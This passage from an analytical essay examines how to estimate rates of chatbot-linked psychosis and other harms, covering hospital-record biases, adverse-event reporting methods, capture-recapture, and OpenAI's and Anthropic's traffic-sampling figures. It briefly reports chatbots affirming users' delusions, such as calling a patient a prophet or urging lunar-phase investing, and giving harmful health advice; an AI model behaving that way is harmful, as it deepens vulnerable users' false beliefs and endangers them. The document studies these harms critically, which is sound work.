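Some of the recorded cases may not be conversational harm, which would make the count too high. The raters had only the notes, and a clinician who has just read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot for an episode that would have happened anyway. If the chatbot made a difference in only half of the 28 cases, and a tenth of all such cases appeared in the notes, the rate would be 0.065%.

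### Are first episodes especially risky?

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable, since 61% of the AI psychosis group were in a first episode. But clinicians have reason to ask first-episode patients more questions, because they are still looking for a cause. If they were twice as likely to discover a chatbot's role in a first episode as in a later one, first episodes would make up only 44% of all cases, discovered or not.

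But that habit alone can't explain the difference between the groups. If clinicians asked all new patients about AI twice as often, they would also find twice as much neutral use among them. Yet only 18% of the neutral group were in a first episode. The odds of a first episode were 7.2 times as high in the AI psychosis group as in the neutral group, though with so few patients the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 31.

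For record-keeping to create such a difference, clinicians would have to treat harmful and neutral use differently. This is quite plausible. During a first admission, a doctor might carefully describe a chatbot that told the patient he was a prophet and leave out one that suggested recipes. Patients who have been ill for years have many more appointments, so a remark about recipes is more likely to end up in some note. The table gives invented chances that a clinician records each kind of use:

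| | First episode | Later episode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | 40% | 20% |
| Neutral use | 5% | 10% |

The formula Jiang and Ding used for selection on two factors gives a multiplier of (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.05), or 4. The observed ratio of 7.2 would then correspond to a true ratio of 1.8, so early psychosis would still be a risk factor, but a much weaker one.

A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean the patient was healthy before it. Of the 28 AI psychosis patients, 17 were in a first episode and 11 in a later one. Since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, at least 14 of the first-episode patients had too. This fits the small number of catalyst cases.

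The study also doesn't give the rate of AI psychosis among first-episode patients, because Bergson and colleagues don't report how many first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated. If there were 1,500 of them and 8,500 patients in later episodes, the rates would be 1.1% for first-episode patients and 0.13% for the rest. With 5,000 in each group, the rates would be 0.34% and 0.22%. A hospital could get the missing number by counting first episodes among all its patients with psychosis, whether or not their notes mention AI.

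### Why the match with OpenAI's figure means little

Bergson and colleagues' comparison with OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users looks even weaker when applied to Vanderbilt's own patients. If 30% of those patients used ChatGPT every week and were no more prone to psychosis than other users, about 45 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but the records contain only 28 cases in more than three years.

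Both figures could still be right, because OpenAI counts signs of distress, which may involve no harm and may never come to a clinician's attention. The Danish figure for all kinds of potentially harmful use, 0.070%, is almost the same as OpenAI's, but it too covers psychiatric patients over nearly three years. News reports add to the confusion about time periods. Becker's, for example, gives OpenAI's figure as the share of users in a given month.

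### Who reaches a clinic

Cases are also missed before anyone writes a note, because severe cases are the most likely to reach a hospital. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with delusions that a chatbot made worse, 800 cases are mild and 200 are severe. If 2% of the mild cases and half of the severe ones lead to an admission, hospital doctors will see 16 mild cases and 100 severe ones. They may conclude that the typical case is severe, although four out of five are mild. Sakata's cases show a similar pattern, since 12 of his 15 patients were in hospital.

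Access to care also affects who appears in the records. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel. In the survey, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share was 27.7% among those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. These figures imply that about 70% of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice had not talked to a physician about their mental health in that time. If one of them had developed a delusion, it would probably have gone unrecorded until someone took them to hospital.

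The same survey suggests that chatbot use is unusually common among clinic patients, so studying only patients can produce Berkson's bias.

Clinicians known for their interest in a problem attract cases too. Suppose a city has 50 psychiatrists who each see two patients a year with AI-related delusions. If one of them appears in the news and the other 49 each begin to refer one such patient a year to her, her caseload rises from two to 51, while the city's total stays at 100. Such referrals can't explain Sakata's original dozen if he saw them before he became known for the subject, but they would make any later count of his harder to interpret. He also tests language models for weaknesses and advises on their safety, according to Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, so he may recognise cases that other psychiatrists miss.

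Interest in the problem can also determine which hospitals researchers study. Vanderbilt's study began because clinicians there had noticed a rise in cases, whereas hospitals where staff noticed no rise had less reason to search their records. The first published rates may therefore come from hospitals with unusually many cases or unusually attentive staff.

### How many patients use chatbots

A hospital that counts only harmful chatbot use can't tell how risky chatbots are for its patients, because it doesn't know how many of them use one. The best way to find out is to ask every patient. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a psychotherapy clinic in western Germany that, for six months, asked new patients about chatbots as part of their routine assessment. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had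 consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Among users who answered a further question, 61% had turned to one in a personal crisis, and two thirds of those found it unhelpful.

Another 236 patients skipped the main question. From their age, sex and diagnoses, the researchers predicted that 29.5% of them had used a chatbot too, but this method would not detect people who left the question blank because they were embarrassed. The true share would be 23% if none of the 236 had used a chatbot and 46% if all of them had. Other surveys of people with mental health conditions, cited by Bernaerts and colleagues, found 38% in the Netherlands and 49% in the United States.

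In the Danish records, by contrast, only 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot for any reason. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in chatbot use, because the Danish data begin before ChatGPT's release and end months before the German survey. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, the notes mentioned chatbots for fewer than one in 20 of those users.

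The risk to patients therefore depends heavily on the denominator:

| Danish patients | Number | The 38 potentially harmful cases as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention a chatbot | 126 | 30% |
| Used a chatbot, if 30% did | about 16,200 | 0.23% |
| All patients | 53,974 | 0.070% |

Staff had much more reason to write about a chatbot that seemed to make a patient worse than about one that helped with a shopping list, so the 30% in the first row is not a good estimate of the share of psychiatric patients using chatbots who may be harmed by them. The second row is closer to the risk among users, but it relies on the notes including every harmful case. If they include only a tenth of those cases, the share is 2.3%. People with schizophrenia may also use chatbots more or less than patients at the German clinic, which mainly treats conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

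Knowing how many patients use chatbots also helps in judging individual cases. If 30% of all psychiatric patients consult one, then about 30% of patients with a new psychosis would do so even if chatbots were harmless. Among 120 such patients, a doctor would find about 36 users, some with long and strange conversations that their illness had produced. A hospital could test for a link by asking similar patients without psychosis the same questions about chatbot use. If 45% of the psychotic patients and 30% of the others were users, the odds ratio would be about 1.9, though early symptoms leading people to chatbots could still explain the difference. Psychiatrists at UCSF call this a "chicken and egg" problem. They and researchers at Stanford are studying patients' chat logs to investigate it.

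### What routine questions would change

Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that when a patient has a new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, clinicians ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs and alcohol. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should regularly check how much their patients use AI and in what way. If clinicians followed this advice, they would record more cases even if harm were no more common.

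An experiment on suicide screening at Vanderbilt suggests how much a prompt could increase recording. Doctors in three neurology clinics assessed 42% of patients flagged as possibly at risk of suicide when a warning interrupted their work, compared with 4% when the information only appeared in the patient's chart (AJMC, 2025). If a prompt about chatbots increased recording by the same factor, Vanderbilt's 28 cases would become 294 and its rate would rise from 0.013% to 0.14%.

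Routine questions would also produce false positives. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients whether they use chatbots, 3,000 say they do, and chatbots have harmed ten of those users. If clinicians recognise all ten but wrongly blame the chatbot in 1% of the other users, they will record about 30 false cases, which is three quarters of all the cases they record. More detailed notes would help later researchers find such mistakes. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes that clinicians cover why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, how it relates to their sense of reality and to risk, and how it affects their daily lives.

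Au Yeung and colleagues ask clinicians to document positive findings in a structured form that researchers can combine. Negative answers matter just as much for estimating risk. Recording only "AI made this patient worse" adds cases to a list, but doesn't give the hospital a comparison group. If it also records "uses AI, no problem" and "doesn't use AI", it can compare the three groups. The hospital should also note when staff began asking, so that nobody later mistakes the jump in recorded cases for a sudden rise in illness.

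## Estimating unreported cases from lists of reported ones

Drug and vaccine regulators also depend on voluntary reports of harm. They have collected these reports for decades, and statisticians have found several ways to learn more from them than a simple count shows. Most of these methods need information that nobody yet collects about chatbots.

### How many side effects go unreported

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), where anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination. The FDA's system for drugs, long known as FAERS, takes voluntary reports from patients and doctors, while manufacturers must report by law. Regulators call the reported problems adverse events, whether or not the product caused them. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year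 in seven databases. On 11 March 2026, it launched a single platform to replace them, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*.

Most adverse events never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives other figures, as does *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) for vaccines.

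| Adverse event | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs, median of 19 studies | 15% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 72% |
| Intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after rotavirus vaccine (VAERS) | 47% |
| Paralytic polio caused by the oral vaccine (VAERS) | 68% |

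A hundred reports could therefore represent about 140 cases or 2,500. Knowing that the cases were severe isn't enough to tell which, since the Canadian programme received reports of only 4% of 674 life-threatening cases.

The median share in the table, 6%, may not apply to chatbots. If it did, the Human Line Project's 185 reports would imply about 3,100 cases. Researchers could calculate the shares in the table only because they had found the cases in some other way, such as by searching hospital records, and nobody has done this for chatbots. Doctors also know that they can report a drug reaction to a regulator, whereas someone harmed by a chatbot has to find a support group that they may never have heard of. The share for chatbots could therefore easily be far below 4%.

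### Surges after publicity

CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that media coverage of a side effect can increase the number of reports. People then report problems they would otherwise have ignored, including some that the vaccine didn't cause.

Suppose a product harms 1,000 people a month and 2% of them report it, which gives 20 reports. After a television documentary, 10% of newly harmed people report, which gives 100. The documentary also prompts reports from 1% of the people who were harmed during the previous year and had stayed silent, which adds about 120. The regulator receives about 220 reports that month, 11 times the usual number, although the product is no more dangerous than before. The next month, the backlog is gone and reports fall by about half, which might look like the result of a safety fix.

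Reporting also depends on how long a product has been on the market, on who reports and on legal requirements. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which used almost 21,000 German reports, concludes that these effects are impossible to separate. All of them could apply to chatbots, whose makers release new models every few months.

Press coverage of chatbots has come in bursts too. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched for articles about specific cases in news published since November 2022. All 71 articles they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 45 articles for which they recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Part of this burst must come from the search, which covered only the first 100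 Google News results for each query. Newspapers widely covered a 14-year-old's suicide in 2024, but the collection includes no articles from that year. A graph of these articles by month therefore doesn't show when the harm occurred, and it doesn't reliably show when the press covered it.

### Why regulators don't calculate rates from reports

The FDA states that its drug reports can't be used to calculate how often an adverse event occurs. Many events go unreported, publicity affects the number of reports, and nobody has to prove that the drug caused the problem. A patient and a manufacturer may report the same event. In a guide to the data files, the FDA also rules out using the data to compare the risks of different drugs.

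The denominator is often missing too. The CDC points out that the number of people who have received a vaccine is usually unavailable, though COVID-19 vaccines are an exception. AI companies do publish the number of people who use their products each week, but dividing an unknown fraction of the cases by that number still doesn't give the rate of harm.

Until May 2025, the public VAERS files included only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. They now include follow-up reports too, so counting each row as a separate adverse event produces a false increase.

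### The reporting odds ratio

Regulators can still look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The table gives invented numbers of reports about chatbots:

| | Delusions | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 140 |
| All other assistants | 40 | 360 |

The reporting odds ratio is the odds that a report about A concerns a delusion, divided by the same odds for the other assistants:

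(60 / 140) / (40 / 360) ≈ 3.9

The ratio needs no denominator, and some kinds of under-reporting don't affect it. If users of A were ten times as likely to report any harm, both numbers in the first row would be ten times as large and the ratio would still be 3.9. It would also stay the same if users of every assistant were twice as likely to report delusions as other harms.

The ratio does change when publicity concerns one harm from one product. If a newspaper series about A and delusions doubled the reports of delusions from 60 to 120, the ratio would rise to 7.7. The same rise would occur if A's maker fixed half of the other harms and reports of them fell from 140 to 70. The assistant would be safer, but the ratio would make it look more closely linked to delusions.

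A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, not a measure of risk. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this ratio and three similar measures to 21 years of VAERS data on a rare nerve disorder. Twenty-six vaccines met the criteria for all four measures, but this does not show that 26 vaccines cause the disorder.

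The articles that Chung and colleagues collected show what can go wrong with chatbots. Among those with a coded outcome, 8 of 10 about Character.AI concerned a suicide, compared with 27 of 49 about ChatGPT. The odds ratio is (8/2) / (27/22), or about 3.3. With so few articles, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 17, and even that is too narrow because several articles can describe the same death. All the Character.AI articles also concerned minors, and a teenager's suicide is more likely to make the news than an adult's stay in hospital. The odds ratio could be high even if the two products were equally dangerous for users of the same age.

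To use the method properly, researchers would need one system that takes reports about many assistants and records the product, the model version and the type of harm. It would also need plenty of reports about ordinary problems, such as bad medical advice or lost sleep, for comparison. A support group for people with delusions can't supply these. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* argues that "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow a label, and a reporting form built around it would also collect too few reports of ordinary problems.

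### Comparing reports with the number expected by chance

Some people fall ill soon after a vaccination by coincidence. To judge whether there are more such cases than usual, researchers need the normal rate of the illness, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* explains. They can then calculate how many cases to expect if the vaccine has no effect:

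expected cases = number of people × normal incidence × length of time

Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Among an assistant's 800 million users, one would expect 200,000 first episodes a year, or about 3,800 a week, even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. If one in 20 of these people discussed their delusions with the assistant, there would be 10,000 disturbing chat logs a year.

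The assumed incidence is realistic. In a 2019 meta-analysis in The Lancet Public Health, Jongsma and colleagues estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). For 800 million users, that interval gives 176,000 to 254,000 new cases a year. Other estimates are about twice as high, partly because studies differ in what they count as psychosis.

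Chatbot users are also probably younger than the general population, and psychosis often begins in early adulthood. Suppose the yearly incidence is 45 per 100,000 among young adults and 15 per 100,000 among everyone else. Among 800 million users, we would expect 168,000 first episodes a year if 20% were young adults, and 216,000 if 40% were. A researcher who got the age mix wrong could mistake the difference of 48,000 for an effect of the chatbot. Adjusting for age would not be enough, because people who are isolated or sleeping badly may be both more prone to psychosis and more likely to talk to a chatbot all night.

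The large expected number doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the incidence by 10%, they would cause 20,000 extra first episodes a year, but a list of a few hundred reports could look the same as if they had caused none.

Because cases are under-reported, finding fewer reports than expected cases is no evidence that a chatbot is safe. Suppose researchers expected 200,000 first episodes of psychosis among users, 220,000 occurred, and 1% of those led to a report. Researchers would have only 2,200 reports, and the chatbot would appear to prevent psychosis even though there were 20,000 more episodes than expected. If there were more reports than expected cases, that would be much stronger evidence of harm, as long as the reports were genuine and the expected number was right, because under-reporting could only have made the excess smaller.

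Researchers can count the cases in the three weeks after a vaccination, but many people use a chatbot every day, so there is also no obvious moment to start counting. Researchers could start when a company releases a new model. At the assumed incidence, about 11,500 of the 800 million users would have a first episode in the next three weeks anyway, so researchers would have to look for an increase above that number.

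The rarer a harm normally is, the fewer reports it takes to make a convincing case that a chatbot contributed to it. In one published case, a 60-year-old man became paranoid and had hallucinations after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide, following information from a chatbot. Hardly anyone develops bromide poisoning by coincidence after asking about salt. A first psychotic episode in a young man who uses ChatGPT is much harder to interpret, because many thousands of such episodes would happen anyway.

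### Capture–recapture

Another method uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a support group knows of 60 cases and a hospital knows of 40, and 12 people are on both lists. The support group has therefore found 12 of the hospital's 40 cases, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all cases, then its 60 are 30% of 200. In general:

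estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both

The two lists contain 88 different people, so 112 of the estimated 200 are on neither. Because so few people are on both lists, the estimate of 200 has a 95% range of roughly 115 to 285 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that everyone on the lists is a real case and that researchers recognise each person who appears twice. It also assumes that the group of cases stays the same while both lists are being compiled. Being on one list must not change a person's chance of being on the other, and on at least one list, every case must have the same chance of appearing.

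These assumptions fail badly for the lists of chatbot cases that exist now. The table shows the effects, keeping the lists at 60 and 40:

| Situation | Overlap found | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 12 | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals double the overlap | 24 | 100 | 200 |
| Researchers miss half of the matches | 6 | 400 | 200 |
| Another 800 people could never reach either list | 12 | 200 | 1,000 |

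Support groups, journalists and researchers often refer people to one another, which is how Moore and colleagues found many of their participants. Comparing the support group's members with the study's participants would therefore show a large overlap and give an estimate that is much too low. If every participant came from the support group, the estimated total would equal the group's membership. If lawyers advise their clients not to give their logs to researchers, however, a list of lawsuits and a list of participants will overlap too little, and the estimate will be too high.

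Missed matches are also likely. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from the logs before passing them to Moore and colleagues, which protects participants but makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether a person in the study also appears in a newspaper or a hospital's records.

The last row probably shows the most serious problem. The estimate stays at 200 no matter how many isolated people still believe their delusions and so never reach a list. Adding a third list lets statisticians allow for referrals between pairs of lists, but they still have to assume something about the people missing from all three.

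Referrals and unreachable people tend to make the estimate too low, but missed matches and false cases can make it too high, so it can't be treated even as a likely minimum. The method would work better with lists compiled independently, such as one region's hospital records and the accounts an AI company had flagged there, if a trusted body could match them without revealing anyone's identity.

### What counts as one case

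All these methods assume that each entry on a list is one harmed person. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) breaks this assumption because its 35 entries are publications, although the abstract describes them as "35 reported instances" in which chatbot use was associated with psychotic symptoms and the introduction calls them clinical cases.

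Only five of the table's 35 entries describe a single patient. Case 17 is a 2023 commentary that warned of possible delusions, Case 14 is a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT, and Case 15 is a test with three simulated patients. Case 34 is an experiment from 2005, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Case 32 covers 36,070 users of Woebot, a therapy app, who formed a good bond with it. The table describes Case 8, a survey of 1,004 students, as showing new or worsening psychotic symptoms, although the rest of its entry concerns depression and dependence on chatbots.

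Abesadze and colleagues label each source by type and write that they don't treat opinion articles as equal to clinical evidence. But someone who reads only the abstract could easily quote 35 cases of psychosis.

No publication appears twice in the table, but some people may be counted more than once. "Case 13" is the review by Chung and colleagues, which covers 36 people in the news. "Case 5" is a man whose delusions ended in a homicide and suicide, and "Case 7" includes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Both resemble widely reported stories, so the man and the boy may be among the 36. "Case 6" is Moore and colleagues' study of donated logs, and some of its participants had also appeared in the press.

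Chung and colleagues linked articles about the same person and counted 36 people in 71 articles, but they calculated their percentages from articles, not people. Their abstract gives suicide as the outcome in 57.4% of "cases", meaning 35 of 61 articles. If those 35 articles covered 10 suicides and the other 26 each covered a different person, suicides would make up 28% of the 36 people. The true share is probably below 57%, because a death that leads to a lawsuit can generate an article at every hearing. Only one of the 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical documents.

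### Plans for reporting chatbot harms

Existing systems have no obvious place for most of these cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that, by May 2026, the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Many people use general-purpose assistants for health questions instead.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that the state's governor convened, recommended a government system for reporting adverse events from AI. In April 2026, the American Medical Association asked Congress to require safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for chatbots, according to MedCity News (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify authorities of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but that category may not include an ordinary chatbot that someone uses for companionship.

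The most detailed design for a reporting system is in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). It would require developers to report a narrow set of severe events and let users and others report anything else voluntarily. The paper also recommends legal protection for people who report. In US aviation, for example, people who report safety problems to a system run by NASA get some protection from penalties such as suspension of their flying certificates.

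A narrow definition is important because AI companies see so many possible cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people a week if it has 800 million weekly users. If the company had to file a report on each of them every week, in less than three months it would file as many reports as the FDA used to process in a year for all its products. Most would concern signs of distress rather than harm that the assistant had contributed to.

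Mandatory reports would still miss many cases, because a company can see what a user typed but not whether the user later lost a job or went to hospital. The number of reports would also jump when reporting became mandatory, as it does after publicity.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share borderline cases with researchers and public health authorities. These cases would make such reports more useful. If 80% of harmed users had chatted through the night, researchers could look for others who had done the same without reported harm. They would still have to contact some of these people, because a company may not have heard what happened to them.

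## Random samples of traffic analysed by AI companies

AI companies store their users' conversations, so they can sample traffic at random instead of relying on reports of harm. Such a sample has a selection ratio of 1 and a known denominator. The estimated rates can still be wrong, because software has to label the conversations and the labels may represent something other than harm.

### OpenAI's estimates

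In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users and messages show three kinds of warning sign:

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages count users in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. A woman who writes that she plans to kill herself is part of the 0.15% whether ChatGPT persuades her to call a friend or helps her write a farewell letter. OpenAI points out that such distress exists in every society, so some of it will appear in any product with hundreds of millions of users. A man who shows no distress but stops taking his heart medication on ChatGPT's advice doesn't appear in the table.

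The two suicide percentages also measure different things. The share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

If users with possible signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would contain such signs. If they sent ten times as many, about one in 70 would. OpenAI didn't publish how many messages these users send, so the 0.07% of users could be mostly people in a week-long crisis or mostly people who sent one or two strange messages.

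OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates that may change materially. It has not said how many conversations it analysed or how it chose them, so calling them a random sample is an assumption.

### Scores on deliberately hard tests

OpenAI's announcement also reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The GPT-5 model from August 2025 complied with the company's guidelines 27% of the time, and the updated model 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 27% score therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with psychotic users.

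| Subject of the test | August model | October model | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

For two of the three subjects, failures fell more on the test than in traffic. If OpenAI chose conversations that an earlier model had handled badly, regression to the mean may explain part of the difference, as in the reruns of DelusionEval.

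OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates behind the last column. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many distressed users received a bad reply, which would be closer to a measure of harm than the number of distressed users.

Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were desirable, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 92% means that an automated grader found 92% of replies in line with OpenAI's rules, and some clinicians might dispute those rules.

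OpenAI later reported that safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These are again relative gains on internal tests, and they don't update the estimate of how many users are in distress.

### When many of the flags are false

Software that screens for signs of psychosis will sometimes wrongly flag a novelist, a psychology student or a woman asking about her brother's illness. When a condition is rare, even a tiny rate of false positives can produce most of the flags.

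Let p be the true share of users with the condition. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The flags come from both groups:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

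The table applies this to OpenAI's 0.07%, assuming 800 million weekly users and 80% sensitivity. The software flags 560,000 people in every row.

| Specificity | Users flagged by mistake | True cases among those flagged | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.088% |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 86% | 0.075% |
| 99.95% | 400,000 | 29% | 0.025% |
| 99.93% | 560,000 | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 99.99% to 99.95% cuts the estimated true rate to a third. Specificity can't be lower than about 99.93%, because the software would then flag more than 0.07% of users even if nobody were ill.

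Missed cases have the opposite effect and lower the estimate. With a specificity of 99.99% and a sensitivity of only 40%, the true rate would be 0.15%, twice the rate in the second row. The 0.07% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

All these error rates are assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't report its own error rates.

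High specificity is especially hard to achieve when counting users, because each message a user sends is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly flags one message in 100,000, a user sends 100 messages a week, and one flagged message is enough to count the user. If the mistakes are independent, about 0.1% of healthy users would be flagged each week, which is more than OpenAI's total. The actual share could be lower, because mistakes would cluster in certain users, such as a novelist who writes about a deluded character all week, and because OpenAI may require more than one flagged message. But heavy users are still more likely to be flagged by mistake, which could make heavy use look more closely linked to psychosis than it is.

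OpenAI could measure much of the problem by having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they confirmed 60% of flagged users, that would be 0.042% of all users. Missed cases are harder to find. If the software missed 0.02% of users, clinicians would have to read the chats of about 5,000 unflagged users to find one, unless they used stratified sampling to concentrate on the more suspicious ones.

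### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, described their methods in far more detail. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They then used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

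A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of the scales measure what the researchers call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. The other four scales cover circumstances that might make such an effect more likely: vulnerability, attachment, dependence on the assistant, and treating it as an authority. The approximate rates below come from the summary that Anthropic published:

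| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

A user who asks "should I send this now?" is an example of mild action distortion, and the severe level means handing over many decisions in different areas of life. Severe reality distortion potential (0.076% of conversations) covers confirmed delusions and fabricated information. In one example from the rating instructions, an assistant encourages a user to invest their life savings according to the phases of the moon.

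Opus also checked the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential for evidence that the distortion had been "actualised", such as the user saying they had acted on a false belief. It found such evidence in about 720 conversations, which is 0.048% of the whole sample (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and roughly one in ten of those it checked. Most of these users still held the belief, so they would have had no reason to complain or to donate their logs.

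Actualised action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Typically, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements, but they could detect it only if users expressed regret in the same conversation.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. (Anthropic's description of the same chart gives 9.5% for relationships.) The 8% measures potential rather than actual harm, so it can include a conversation in which a user repeatedly asks what to text someone after a date. Evidence of actual distortion appeared in only about 0.6% of relationship conversations.

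### How reliable the labels are

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%.

An error of one level matters when the lower level is much more common. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If Opus wrongly rated 5% of the moderate conversations as severe and made no mistakes in the other direction, about a quarter of the conversations it labelled severe would really be moderate.

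The 50 conversations were also unusual in that they were all in English, users had rated them, and the researchers had deliberately included many that looked severe. Including many such cases is a sensible way to test whether a model recognises bad ones, but it can't show how often the model wrongly flags a conversation as severe. One would need about 30,000 conversations without the problem, with no false flags among them, to be 95% confident that specificity is at least 99.99%.

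For actualised reality distortion, the researchers adjusted the classifier's instructions until its results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have made many obvious mistakes when they searched a large collection for such a rare event. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't provide an error rate. If specificity were 99.98% and sensitivity 60%, the corrected rate would be 0.047%, almost the same as the published figure. If they were 99.99% and 30%, it would be about 0.13%. The published confidence interval is much narrower than this range because it reflects only random sampling error.

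The results contain some mistakes. The scale for treating Claude as an authority also counted users who wanted Claude to call *them* "Master", and this reversed pattern was the second most common type among the 539 conversations the researchers analysed for that scale. Opus rated another group of users as moderately vulnerable, but they were writing fiction about characters in crisis, and only two briefly mentioned real distress or said they were working through trauma.

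In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first, smaller model also wrongly discarded 11.7% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If it discarded the same share of severe cases in ordinary traffic, the corrected rate of severe reality distortion potential would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the ratings.

### Conversations that users chose to rate

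Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users chose which conversations to rate, so comparing these with the random sample from the same service shows roughly how much self-selection can affect the estimates.

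| | Random sample, December 2025 | Rated conversations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reality distortion potential | 1.7% | about 5% (November 2025) | 3 |
| Moderate user vulnerability | 1.8% | about 4% (November 2025) | 2 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | about 1% (August 2025) | 21 |

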